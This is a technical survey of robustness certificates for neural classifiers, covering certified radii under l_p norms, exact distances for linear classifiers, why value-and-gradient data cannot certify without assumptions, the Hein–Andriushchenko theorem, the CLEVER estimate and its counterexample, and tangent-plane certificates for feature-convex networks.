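# Robustness certificates for neural classifiers with and without knowledge of the architecture: tightness and cost

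## Certified radii, norms and the distance to the decision boundary

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given input. Such proofs are needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier changes its answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the systematic study of the problem to two groups, led by Battista Biggio in 2013 and Christian Szegedy in 2014. Many defences followed, and stronger attacks broke a good number of them. A stronger attack cannot break a certificate, because the proof covers every perturbation up to the stated size, however an attacker finds it.

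Some certification methods work through a network's layers, weight by weight, while others use only the function that the network computes. For networks with a certain convex form, for example, *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula that calculates a safe distance using the network's value and gradient at a single point. Such methods can be compared by how close the proven distance comes to the real distance to the decision boundary, and by how much computation the proof takes.

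### Scores, perturbations and norms

A classifier usually computes one score per class from an input x, a list of d numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and picks the class with the highest score. With two classes, it can instead compare a single score with a threshold. For example, a spam filter might flag every message that scores above zero. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest or, when there is only one score, that score minus the threshold. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the margin is zero.

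An attacker adds a perturbation δ, another list of d numbers, to get x + δ. Whether δ is small depends on the norm used to measure it. The l_1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates, the l_2 norm is straight-line length, and the l_∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any coordinate. All three belong to the l_p family, in which the size of δ is (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p), and l_∞ is the limit as p goes to infinity.

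The choice of norm greatly affects what the attacker may do. In a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 784 values between 0 and 1, an l_∞ limit of 0.1 lets the attacker shift every pixel by 0.1 at once. Under l_1, the sizes of the changes must sum to at most 0.1, so one pixel can move by 0.1, or ten pixels by 0.01 each. Under l_2, one pixel can move by 0.1, or all 784 by about 0.0036. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, estimated the smallest successful perturbations for an image network called VGG-19 and found them spread over all the pixels for large p and concentrated on a few for p near 1.

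### The true distance and its two bounds

The true distance at x is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, and it is very hard to compute for deep networks. *MACER* (2020), which proposes a training method that enlarges certified radii, cites a proof that computing the distance in the l_1 norm is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

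What one can do is bracket it:

certified radius ≤ true distance ≤ size of any successful attack

An attack searches for a perturbation that flips the decision. If it finds one of size 0.8, the true distance to the decision boundary is at most 0.8. If it finds none, this gives no lower bound on the distance, since a better search might have succeeded. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that attacks can miss, while certificates are rigorous but often conservative.

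*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) formally defines two properties of a certified radius. A radius R is sound if no perturbation of size up to R changes the decision. A sound radius is also complete if every larger radius allows a perturbation that changes the decision. A sound and complete radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary, apart from differing conventions about the boundary itself. Most methods for neural networks guarantee only soundness. Randomized smoothing, which certifies a classifier's majority vote under random noise, guarantees soundness only with high probability.

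A program that returns radius 0 for every input is sound and instant but useless, so researchers also care about tightness, which is how close the certified radius is to the true distance for the same network and input. The true distance is usually unknown, so they tend to use the result of an attack instead. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), which certifies models that predict a number instead of a class, reports attack radii 3.4 times as large as the certified ones on average. The attack may not have found the nearest failure, so the certified radii are too small by a factor of at most 3.4 on average. The same ratio also tests soundness, because a value below 1 would mean that the attack had succeeded inside the certified ball. Two of the samples had ratios below 1.

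A certified radius can be small because the proof is loose or because the input lies close to the decision boundary. A tighter proof helps only in the first case, so getting a larger radius in the second requires changing the classifier.

Researchers measure a classifier's robustness over a whole test set by its certified accuracy, the share of inputs that it both labels correctly and certifies at a chosen radius. If it labels 90 of 100 images correctly, and 60 of those 90 have a certified radius of at least 0.5, its certified accuracy at 0.5 is 60%. At radius zero, certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) notes that certified accuracy understates how robust a classifier is, while accuracy under attack overstates it. The two figures therefore bracket robustness over the data set, like the earlier bracket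 for a single input.

A method's computational demands are harder to reduce to one number. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that comparisons should cover hardware requirements, computing time and how much of the work can run in parallel. Randomized smoothing runs the network a great many times, but those runs can be split across processors and need no more memory than the network does. Methods that push bounds through the layers may need only one pass, but that pass can be slow and use a lot of memory. A method can also reduce accuracy if it requires special training. The 2024 study of Bayes errors reported that the best accuracy from certified training on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, was typically half that of standard training.

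### The linear classifier, where the distance is exact

For a linear classifier, the lower and upper bounds on the distance to the decision boundary coincide. The classifier computes the score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of d weights and b is a constant, and decides by the sign. A perturbation δ changes this score by exactly w·δ for every x, so we only need to find how much a perturbation of a given size can change the score.

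The dual norm answers that. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the dual norm of w as the largest value that |w·δ| can take when δ has norm at most 1. For the l_p norm the dual is the l_q norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The l_2 norm is therefore its own dual, while l_1 and l_∞ are dual to each other. Hölder's inequality states the bound for perturbations of any size:

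|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p

To reach the boundary, δ must cancel the whole score, so |w·δ| must be at least |f(x)|. Hölder's inequality then gives ‖δ‖_p ≥ |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q. Any smaller perturbation does not change the decision, so the right-hand side is a sound certificate.

The radius r = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q is also the true distance to the decision boundary, because some perturbation of exactly that size reaches it. Under l_∞, the attacker moves every coordinate by r, each in the direction that pushes the score towards zero. Under l_1, the attacker moves only the coordinate with the largest |w_i|. Under l_2, the attacker moves straight along w or against it. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) quotes a general formula, due to Melachrinoudis, in which coordinate i moves in proportion to |w_i|^(q−1).

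For w = (4, 3), b = −4 and the input x = (2, 1), the score is 8 + 3 − 4 = 7.

| Perturbation norm | Dual norm of w | True distance | Smallest perturbation | Boundary point reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | largest weight: 4 | 7/4 = 1.75 | (−1.75, 0) | (0.25, 1) |
| l_2 | √(16 + 9) = 5 | 7/5 = 1.4 | (−1.12, −0.84) | (0.88, 0.16) |
| l_∞ | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/7 = 1 | (−1, −1) | (1, 0) |

All three boundary points satisfy 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 4 = 0. Franceschi and colleagues prove the formula by expanding a ball around x until it touches the boundary. In the table's example, the l_∞ ball is a square that touches the line at a corner, the l_1 ball is a diamond that touches it at a tip, and the l_2 ball is a disc that touches it at a point of tangency. The same classifier and input therefore have three different true distances, so a radius is meaningful only when its norm is stated.

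With more than two classes, the calculation runs once for each rival class. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, divide the score gap between the predicted class c and each rival j by the dual norm of w_c − w_j and take the smallest result. They also handle inputs restricted to a range, such as pixels between 0 and 1. These limits only reduce the attacker's options, so a radius computed without them is still valid.

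In high dimensions the three distances differ greatly. Suppose a linear classifier on 784-pixel images gives every pixel a weight of 0.01, and an image has a margin of 0.7. The l_1 distance is 0.7/0.01 = 70, the l_2 distance is 0.7/0.28 = 2.5, and the l_∞ distance is 0.7/7.84, or about 0.09. Shifting every pixel by 9% of the brightness range can therefore flip the decision, although each pixel has little effect on its own. According to Zhao, adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents because the small effects of many coordinates add up in this way.

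A classifier can withstand a lot of random noise on an input that is still very close to the decision boundary in one particular direction. Franceschi and colleagues showed that, for a linear classifier, random l_2 noise must be larger than the worst-case perturbation by a factor of order √d to flip the decision with a fixed small probability. Here d is the input dimension, so for 784 pixels √d is 28.

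### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. A network that confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign may well have a large certified radius around that input. Cullen and colleagues conclude that this is a security problem, because the input may already be the product of an attack. A spammer who edits a message until it passes the filter could end up with a message that is certified as legitimate.

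Certified radii should also be considered alongside accuracy. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that moving the threshold of a two-class classifier far enough makes it always predict the same class. It then has infinite radii for that class and zero accuracy on the other.

The guarantee covers only perturbations inside the stated norm ball. Rotating an image by a few degrees can change many pixels by a lot, and a small l_p ball usually does not contain the result. A radius in one norm implies a radius in another, but the implied radius is sometimes far below the true distance to the decision boundary. By a theorem of Cullen and colleagues, a certified l_p radius r guarantees safety in the l_q norm (where q need not be the dual of p) only up to r times the smaller of 1 and d^(1/q − 1/p). For the equal-weights classifier above, the l_2 radius of 2.5 converts to 2.5/28 in l_∞, about 0.09, which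 is exact. In l_1 it converts to 2.5, but the true distance is 70. A method that computes the radius directly in each norm avoids that loss.

The proofs assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but programs round, so a computed radius can be slightly too large. Jin and colleagues searched for adversarial perturbations between the exact radius and the rounded one. They succeeded more than half the time against random linear classifiers, for which the formula is exact in real arithmetic, and up to 15% of the time against a neural network for handwritten digits. These rates are for perturbations whose size was also measured in ordinary floating-point arithmetic; with a stricter measurement, the rates fell but stayed above zero. Subtracting a small constant from the radius does not solve the problem in general, because the error depends on the data and the model. Jin and colleagues instead propose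 interval arithmetic, which keeps guaranteed lower and upper bounds on every intermediate result.

### Beyond straight boundaries

Extending the linear formula to neural networks requires four more concepts. The gradient ∇f(x) gives the rate at which the score changes with each input coordinate; for a linear classifier it equals w everywhere. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points. For a smooth score, it equals the largest dual norm of the gradient over all inputs, so a linear classifier's distance to the decision boundary is also the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. A function is convex if the line segment between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph, which implies that the graph never falls below any of its tangent planes. A ReLU unit, the standard building block of many networks, outputs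 max(0, z) for an input z.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. The gradient is constant within each linear region, so the linear formula would apply there, but the next region can be much steeper, and this can't be determined from the function's value and gradient at x. Certificates for nonlinear networks therefore need information about the function away from x. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of ResNet-56, a standard image network, around one CIFAR-10 photograph. Although the margin is 10.2 at the photograph itself, it falls to zero within an l_2 distance of about 0.07.

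## What a certificate must assume about the whole function

A certificate can use facts about the function away from x without using the network's layers, and researchers then tend to call it independent of the architecture. The phrase can mean at least four things:

- The formula contains no layers. It refers to the classifier's scores, gradients and overall properties, but not to individual weights.
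- The computation needs only outputs and gradients, so someone who can run the network but cannot inspect it could still compute the radius.
- The proof needs no premise about the function, and would hold for any classifier at all.
- Training stays the same, so the certificate applies to a network that someone trained without robustness in mind.

A method can have some of these properties and lack others. For example, the formula that divides the margin by the Lipschitz constant doesn't refer to layers, but people usually calculate the constant from the weights of every layer. Every useful certificate must assume something about the function.

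### Why values and gradients are never enough

Suppose a program evaluates a two-class score f and its gradient at finitely many points, including x, where the score is positive. It then certifies a radius R greater than zero. Pick any point z within distance R of x that the program did not evaluate. If f(z) is negative, the certificate is already false, so suppose that it is positive. Let ρ be the l_2 distance from z to the nearest evaluated point, and define a bump:

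b(y) = (1 − ‖y − z‖₂²/ρ²)² where ‖y − z‖₂ < ρ, and b(y) = 0 elsewhere

The bump b equals 1 at z, and its value and gradient are zero at distance ρ or more from z. For any number C larger than f(z), the classifier f − C·b has the same score and gradient as f at every evaluated point, so the program runs the same steps and certifies the same R. But the new classifier's score at z is negative, so the decision changes within distance R and the certificate is false. The same construction works for every positive R, so the only radius that is sound for all functions is zero.

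Choosing each point in light of earlier answers doesn't help, because both classifiers return the same answers. Choosing points at random doesn't help much either, because the bump can be so narrow that the program will almost certainly miss it.

The linear classifier from the previous section has score 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 4, which is 7 at the input (2, 1), and the l_2 distance from that input to the boundary is 1.4. Subtracting a bump of radius 0.005 and height 8 centered at (2.01, 1) leaves the score and gradient at (2, 1) unchanged but reduces the distance to less than 0.01. However, the new function is much steeper, because its score falls by about 8 over a distance of 0.005, an average slope of about 1,600, compared with 5 for the original.

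Mathematicians who study numerical algorithms call such a construction a fooling function, as the survey *Approximation of Functions* (2026) explains. *Uniform recovery of high-dimensional $C^r$-functions* (2018) builds one for any finite set of points by shrinking and shifting a bump to fit inside a ball that contains none of the points. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2017) places a negative bump close to the origin to show how many steps an optimization algorithm needs.

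The function max(0, 1 − ‖y − z‖₁/ρ) is very similar to b, and a ReLU network can compute it with 2d + 1 ReLU units, since each |y_i − z_i| is the sum of two of them. Knowing that the classifier is a ReLU network of unknown size and weights is therefore not enough for a certificate.

Networks with smooth activations such as tanh compute analytic functions, which equal their own power series around every point. *New lower bounds for the integration of periodic functions* (2023) points out that the bump technique fails for analytic functions, since one that vanishes outside a bounded region vanishes everywhere. The product of the squared distances ‖y − x_i‖₂² to all the evaluated points x_i works instead. It is analytic, its value and gradient are zero at every x_i, and it is positive everywhere else, so subtracting a large enough multiple of it changes the decision at z. A certificate therefore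 needs a numerical limit on how quickly the function can change, not just the knowledge that it is smooth.

Trained networks can also be very steep. In the ResNet-56 example from the previous section, the margin fell with an average slope of roughly 146.

### The premises in use

A useful premise limits what the function can do between the evaluated points. A Lipschitz bound limits its slope, so a bound of 5 would exclude the bump in the example. A curvature bound limits how fast the gradient can change, so the function can't turn sharply downward. Convexity excludes any dip below a tangent plane. In randomized smoothing, the added noise ensures that a narrow bump hardly affects the majority vote. A method can also use the weights, which determine the function everywhere. Because the true distance is so hard to compute, most methods that use the weights find only a lower bound on it.

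A Lipschitz premise is rarely hard to satisfy in principle. Brau and colleagues point out that every feed-forward network built from standard layers, other than attention layers, is Lipschitz. But after ordinary training, the value of the constant is unknown.

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies a certifier that can query only the classifier's labels but is given a class of functions containing the classifier. For example, suppose each input is a single number and the classifier outputs "yes" above some unknown threshold. The labels at x − r, x and x + r then determine whether the decision is constant within distance r of x, because the label changes only once. The paper calls such a set of points a witness set and shows that finite witness sets make certification possible with finitely many queries. For some other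 simple classes, no finite number of queries is enough, and some classes remain impossible to certify even under a more tolerant definition of certification.

### The Hein–Andriushchenko theorem

Hein and Andriushchenko proved a certificate that holds for any l_p norm and any classifier whose scores have continuous gradients. Let f_j be the score for class j, c the predicted class, and g_j = f_c − f_j the score gap between c and a rival class j. The decision can change only if one of these gaps falls to zero.

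1. Follow the straight line from x to x + δ. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the gap at the end is the gap at the start plus the accumulated change:

   g_j(x + δ) = g_j(x) + ∫₀¹ ∇g_j(x + tδ)·δ dt

2. If rival j catches up, the left-hand side is zero or negative, so the integral must cancel the whole of g_j(x). Hölder's inequality limits the size of the integrand at each point, which gives:

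   g_j(x) ≤ ‖δ‖_p ∫₀¹ ‖∇g_j(x + tδ)‖_q dt

3. Consider only perturbations of size at most R. The whole line then lies in the ball of radius R around x. Let M_j(R) be the largest value of ‖∇g_j‖_q in that ball. The integral is at most M_j(R), so ‖δ‖_p must be at least g_j(x)/M_j(R).

4. Take the smallest such bound over all rivals. The argument covers only perturbations up to R, so the radius cannot exceed R either. Finally, choose the R that gives the best result:

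   α = max over R > 0 of min{ R, min over j of g_j(x)/M_j(R) }

No perturbation smaller than α changes the decision. A larger R raises the cap but also enlarges the region over which M_j(R) takes its maximum, so the best R balances the two.

For example, suppose that in one dimension the score gap is g(y) = 1 − y² and x = 0. The gap at x is 1, and the true distance to the decision boundary is 1. The gradient at x is zero, so the linear formula would wrongly give an infinite radius. Within distance R of x the steepest slope is 2R, so the theorem certifies the smaller of R and 1/(2R). This is largest when the two are equal, at R = 1/√2, which gives a certified radius of about 0.71. That is 0.29 less than the true distance because the bound uses the steepest slope over the whole distance. A certificate based on the global Lipschitz constant would give no positive radius, because the slope of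 g is unbounded.

The formula for α does not refer to the network's layers, and the theorem does not restrict how the classifier is trained. But M_j(R) is a maximum over infinitely many points, and by the bump argument, gradients at finitely many points cannot bound it without a further assumption.

### Bounding the gradient over a ball

Hein and Andriushchenko derived bounds on M_j(R) in the l_2 norm for two kinds of classifier. The first kind uses Gaussian kernels, and its score for a class is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions, one centred on each training example. The squared norm of ∇g_j is then a sum over all pairs of training examples, and they bounded each term separately over the ball. The result is sound but loose (they call it "not very tight"), because the terms don't all reach their worst values at the same point. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a benchmark of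 handwritten digits, the sum has 3.6 billion terms, so they computed the guarantees only for the best parameter settings.

The second kind is a network with one hidden layer. Hidden unit r computes σ(u_r·x), where u_r is its list of input weights and σ is a smooth approximation of ReLU. The squared norm of ∇g_j at a point y is a sum over pairs of hidden units:

‖∇g_j(y)‖₂² = Σ_r Σ_m β_rm σ′(u_r·y) σ′(u_m·y)

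The coefficients β_rm depend only on the weights. Within distance R of x, the input to unit r stays between u_r·x − R‖u_r‖₂ and u_r·x + R‖u_r‖₂. The slope σ′ increases with its input, so its extreme values lie at the ends of this range. The bound uses the upper end for terms with positive β_rm and the lower end for terms with negative β_rm. With the 1,024 hidden units used in the experiments, the bound has about a million terms.

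In principle the same technique works for deeper networks, but the computation required grows rapidly because it must consider almost every path through the network separately. Hein and Andriushchenko could report only the size of successful attacks for residual networks with 32 layers.

Hein and Andriushchenko also tested whether it was worth bounding the gradient locally. For a network with one hidden layer, a global bound is easy to compute and only has to be computed once for all inputs. It is the norm of the difference between two rows of output weights, multiplied by the largest singular value of the hidden weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. But the global bound gave smaller radii than the local one in every setting they tried. On MNIST without regularization, the global radius was on average 69% of the local one. On CIFAR-10 with dropout, a training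 method that randomly switches off units, it was 13%. They explain that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them. A global bound reflects these sharp changes even when x is far from any of them.

### Splitting off the last layer

Most classification networks end in a linear layer. One can therefore split them into a feature map φ and a linear output function, which computes the score W_c·φ(x) + b_c for class c. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, applied the theorem to this form. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score gap between classes c and k is J(y)ᵀ(W_c − W_k). Here J(y) is the Jacobian of the feature map, the matrix that lists how fast each feature changes with each input coordinate. Any perturbation of size at most R that makes class k win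 must then satisfy:

‖δ‖_p ≥ [(W_c − W_k)·φ(x) + b_c − b_k] / ‖W_c − W_k‖_q × 1 / (max over the ball of ‖J(y)‖_p)

Here ‖J(y)‖_p is the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch a vector, measured in the l_p norm. The first fraction is the exact distance formula for a linear classifier, applied to the features instead of the input. The second converts that distance back into input space. Suppose φ(x) lies 3 units from the boundary in feature space, the feature map stretches distances at most sixfold near x, and R is at least 0.5. Then the input is at least 0.5 from the boundary.

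The first fraction needs only the features of x and the last layer's weights. The Jacobian term is a maximum over a ball, just like M_j(R), and Yang and colleagues use the hidden layers to bound it. The Jacobian is a product of those layers' weight matrices and the slopes of the activations. If no slope exceeds 1, the Jacobian's l_2 norm is at most the product of the matrices' largest singular values. The proof therefore still depends on every hidden layer, although the split makes the formula look simpler.

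Dividing the classifier into a feature map and an output layer is useful when people train the feature map once and attach different output layers later. They can bound the stretch of the feature map over the whole input space once and reuse that bound for any linear output layer. Yang and colleagues used this idea to design a training penalty on the singular values of the hidden layers. They measured its effect with an attack, so their reported distances are upper bounds and not certified radii. Pfrommer and colleagues use the same division but allow the output function to be convex instead of linear.

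### The best radius from a Lipschitz constant alone

Suppose that someone does supply a Lipschitz constant L for a two-class score that is positive at x. The certified radius is f(x)/L, and no better radius follows from the score and the constant alone. To see why, consider a cone with its tip at x:

h(y) = f(x) − L‖y − x‖_p

The function h(y) = f(x) − L‖y − x‖ has the same score at x and the same Lipschitz constant L as f, and it reaches zero at distance f(x)/L from x in every direction. A certificate computed only from f(x) and L therefore cannot guarantee a larger radius for f, because the same certificate would be false for h.

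Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, prove the corresponding result for several classes. When L bounds the change in the whole list of scores, measured in the l_p norm, the radius is the margin divided by L, multiplied by 2^(1/p)/2. This factor is 1 for l_1, about 0.71 for l_2 and 0.5 for l_∞. It comes from the smallest change that produces a tie, which lowers the top score by half the margin and raises its rival by the other half. The factor cannot be improved, because some function satisfying the same bound L changes in exactly this way at this distance.

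Also knowing the gradient v at x does not help unless its dual norm equals L. For any small ε > 0, the smaller of f(x) + v·(y − x) and f(x) + ε − L‖y − x‖_p has the same value and gradient as f at x and never exceeds the allowed slope, yet it reaches zero by distance (f(x) + ε)/L. If f is convex, however, a single gradient bounds the function everywhere.

Evaluating the score at more points enlarges the certified ball around x only slowly. Each point x_i with a positive score certifies a ball of radius f(x_i)/L around itself. Outside these balls, a function with the same scores and the same constant L can be negative. Enlarging the ball around x therefore requires covering the extra region with smaller balls, and the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension. *The sample complexity of level set approximation* (2020) proves a related lower bound for the harder task of locating a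 whole decision boundary. It shows that a deterministic algorithm that makes too few evaluations fails on some function within the allowed smoothness.

These results concern the worst function with a given constant, and a particular network may be much better or worse suited to the certificate. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves that for any decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce, there is a Lipschitz function with the same boundary for which the certificate is exact. The signed distance to the boundary is one example, because it changes at rate 1 straight towards the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe classifiers designed to have this property. A Lipschitz radius may therefore be loose because of how the network represents its boundary, and a different training method could tighten it, but this doesn't help someone who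 has to certify an existing network as it is.

### CLEVER and the limits of sampling

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to avoid this difficulty by estimating M_j(R) from samples. Their method, CLEVER, draws batches of random points from the ball around x, computes the gradient norm at each point and keeps the largest value from each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima and uses the distribution's finite upper endpoint as the estimate of M_j(R). The CLEVER score is the score gap divided by this estimate, capped at R.

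The theory behind the score is sound. Weng and colleagues extended the Hein–Andriushchenko theorem to ReLU networks, whose gradients change abruptly between linear regions. They also computed scores for ResNet, Inception-v3 and other image networks far larger than the one-layer formula could handle. They presented CLEVER as the first attack-independent robustness measure that applies to any neural network classifier.

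But the bump argument implies that a score of this kind cannot be a certificate, and *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a counterexample. It is an ordinary, vulnerable network whose input is first rounded, for example to 255 steps per unit. Rounding leaves the network just as vulnerable to perturbations larger than a step, but makes its gradient zero almost everywhere. The gradient will therefore be zero at all of CLEVER's random points, and CLEVER will score the network as highly robust, as if it were constant.

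CLEVER requires a Lipschitz function, and rounding produces jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp. This makes the function Lipschitz, and narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling a non-zero gradient arbitrarily small. The score can therefore exceed the true distance; as Goodfellow puts it, "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Something similar can happen by accident, without warning, when numerical rounding turns very small gradients into zeros.

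Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that they had designed the method for people who know how the network processes its input, and who can therefore spot the rounding step and treat it as the identity when computing gradients. When they tested this on a 121-layer network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average score for the closest rival class was 0.142 without rounding and 0.102 when they reduced the images from 8 bits per colour channel to 3, so the rounding did not inflate it. This is a reasonable answer for a designer who wants a diagnostic tool. But the method then requires more than outputs and gradients, because the user must know where the gradients are misleading, and the score is still an estimate.

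The same follow-up contains a genuine certificate based on curvature. Let γ be the score gap at x and b the dual norm of its gradient there. Let a be an upper bound on the curvature in the ball, meaning the norm of the matrix of second derivatives. A second-order expansion shows that the gap after a perturbation of size r is at least γ − br − ar²/2. This stays positive up to:

r = (−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) / a

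For the earlier example 1 − y² at zero, γ = 1, b = 0 and a = 2, so r = 1, which is the true distance, whereas the Hein–Andriushchenko radius was 0.71. In their experiments, Weng and colleagues also estimated the value of a by sampling, so they obtained scores instead of certificates. The second-order scores were not consistently better. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, they averaged 0.026 against 0.024 when the target was the closest rival class, but 0.051 against 0.057 when it was the least likely class.

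A milder version of this mistake can occur even in methods that use the weights. Many calculate singular values by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix and approaches the largest singular value from below. If the program stops early, the computed Lipschitz constant may be too small and the certified radius too large. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier implementations of such certifiers were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit. They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

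Sampling can also support a guarantee about how common fragile inputs are. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) draw inputs at random, use an existing method (the "oracle") to find each input's distance to the decision boundary, and record the network's confidence in each answer. If every sampled input with confidence of at least κ is at least ρ from the boundary, then, with high probability over the choice of sample, only a small share of all inputs that confident are closer than ρ.

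The sample size does not depend on the input dimension, the number of classes or the network, because the proof uses only each input's distance and confidence. Blohm and colleagues used 989,534 samples to limit the share of exceptions to 1%, with 99% certainty, for confidence levels that at least 1% of inputs reach. They used 31,635 samples for a limit of 5% and confidence levels that at least 5% of inputs reach. They checked the guarantees against separate test images in 230 trials, and 211 were consistent. They suggest that some violations arose because they simulated fresh data by adding noise to existing images.

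This still requires an assumption about the function, because the oracle has to search the neighbourhood of every sampled input. One oracle was an attack, which can miss closer adversarial examples, and another propagated bounds through the layers. The guarantee also applies to inputs drawn at random from the data. It gives no certified radius for any particular input, and an attacker can search for the rare fragile ones.

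## The certificate for a convex output function on a Lipschitz feature map

If a score is convex, its tangent plane at any one point bounds it from below everywhere, which rules out the downward bumps of the previous section. Pfrommer and colleagues use this bound to certify classifiers they call feature-convex. The certificate covers only one of two classes, so they begin with problems where only one class needs it.

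### One sensitive class

Many attackers want only one kind of error. A spammer wants the filter to accept spam as legitimate and gains nothing if it flags legitimate mail. Pfrommer and colleagues see the same pattern in malware detection, network traffic filtering, hate speech removal and financial fraud detection. They call the class that the attacker tries to escape the sensitive class, and certify only inputs that the classifier assigns to that class.

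Earlier work on such problems mostly dealt with attackers who add content, such as a spammer who pads a message with harmless words in a "good word" attack. Some malware researchers responded with monotonic classifiers, whose malware score never falls when a file gains features, so additions cannot hide the malware. Those guarantees don't cover an attacker who alters existing content, but a norm ball includes both kinds of change.

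The classifier predicts the sensitive class if its score plus a number τ is greater than zero, and the other class otherwise. Whoever runs the classifier chooses τ. Raising τ increases the certified radii but lowers accuracy on the other class. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore set τ for each method they compare so that the two classes have equal accuracy.

### The classifier and its network

A feature-convex classifier computes its score as g(φ(x)). The feature map φ turns the d input numbers into q features and must have a finite Lipschitz constant Lip_p(φ), with inputs and features both measured in the l_p norm. The output function g turns the features into a single score and must be convex. The definition requires nothing else, so neither function has to be built from layers.

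To obtain a convex g in practice, Pfrommer and colleagues use an input-convex neural network. Let h₀ = φ(x) be the features. The hidden layers and the score are then

h_l = ReLU(A_l h_{l−1} + C_l h₀ + b_l) for l = 1, …, L − 1

g(h₀) = A_L h_{L−1} + C_L h₀ + b_L

All weights in the matrices A₂ to A_L must be nonnegative. The weights in A₁ and C_l and the constants b_l can have any sign.

Amos, Xu and Kolter introduced this design in *Input Convex Neural Networks* (2016) because they wanted networks whose output could be minimised efficiently over the inputs, for example to fill in the missing part of an image. Their proof of convexity works through the layers in order. The inputs to the first ReLU units are linear in the features, and therefore convex. ReLU is convex and never decreases, so applying it to a convex function gives another convex function. The next layer adds these functions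 together with non-negative weights and adds the linear term C_l h₀ + b_l, and both steps preserve convexity. The same argument applies to every later layer. A negative weight would break the argument, because −ReLU(z) is concave.

The matrices C_l are called passthrough connections because they carry the features directly to the deeper layers. An ordinary ReLU network doesn't need them because it can copy a number z through a layer as ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). This requires a weight of −1, which an input-convex network cannot use. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) still describes the same combination of non-negative weights and connections from the input.

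The sign constraint still allows many architectures. Convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights all over an image, are linear, so they can replace the matrices. Amos and colleagues note that well-known image networks such as AlexNet and VGG can be made input-convex in this way. In their harder image experiments, Pfrommer and colleagues dropped the passthrough connections and instead added each later convolution's input to its output, which also preserves convexity.

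Training is ordinary gradient descent with one extra operation, which resets any negative constrained weight to zero. Pfrommer and colleagues started these weights at small positive values, because the usual random starting values are centred on zero. They also penalised the size of the network's gradient, which enlarges the certified radii, but the certificate is valid without this penalty.

### The theorem and its proof

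Suppose that the classifier assigns x to the sensitive class, and take τ = 0 for now, so that g(φ(x)) > 0. Theorem 3.1 of Pfrommer and colleagues states that no perturbation δ with ‖δ‖_p < r(x) changes the decision, where

r(x) = g(φ(x)) / ( Lip_p(φ) · ‖∇g(φ(x))‖_q )

and 1/p + 1/q = 1 as before. This r(x) is the tangent-plane radius. The proof first finds a safe distance among the features and then converts it into a distance among the inputs.

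1. Tangent plane. Because g is convex, every feature vector z satisfies

   g(z) ≥ g(φ(x)) + ∇g(φ(x))·(z − φ(x))

By Hölder's inequality, the last term is at least −‖∇g(φ(x))‖_q ‖z − φ(x)‖_p. The score at z is therefore positive whenever ‖z − φ(x)‖_p < g(φ(x)) / ‖∇g(φ(x))‖_q.

2. Lipschitz transfer. Perturbing the input by δ moves the features by at most Lip_p(φ)‖δ‖_p. If ‖δ‖_p < r(x), the features stay within the safe distance from step 1, so the score remains positive.

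The distance in step 1 is the linear classifier's distance formula, applied to the tangent plane instead of the score itself.

The transfer step works for any certificate in feature space. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) obtains a feature-space radius differently, by bounding how much a network's loss can rise, and also divides it by the feature map's Lipschitz constant. The paper notes that the result certifies inputs only if that constant has an independent justification. A constant estimated from samples would have the same problem as CLEVER.

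The Hein–Andriushchenko theorem requires the steepest slope anywhere in a ball, but for a convex function the slope at the input is enough. Along any straight line, the slope of a convex function never decreases. If the score initially falls by 3 per unit of distance, it may later fall more slowly or rise, but it can never fall faster. The function can be much steeper elsewhere in the ball without endangering the decision, because along any line from the input, a slope steeper than the initial one must be upward.

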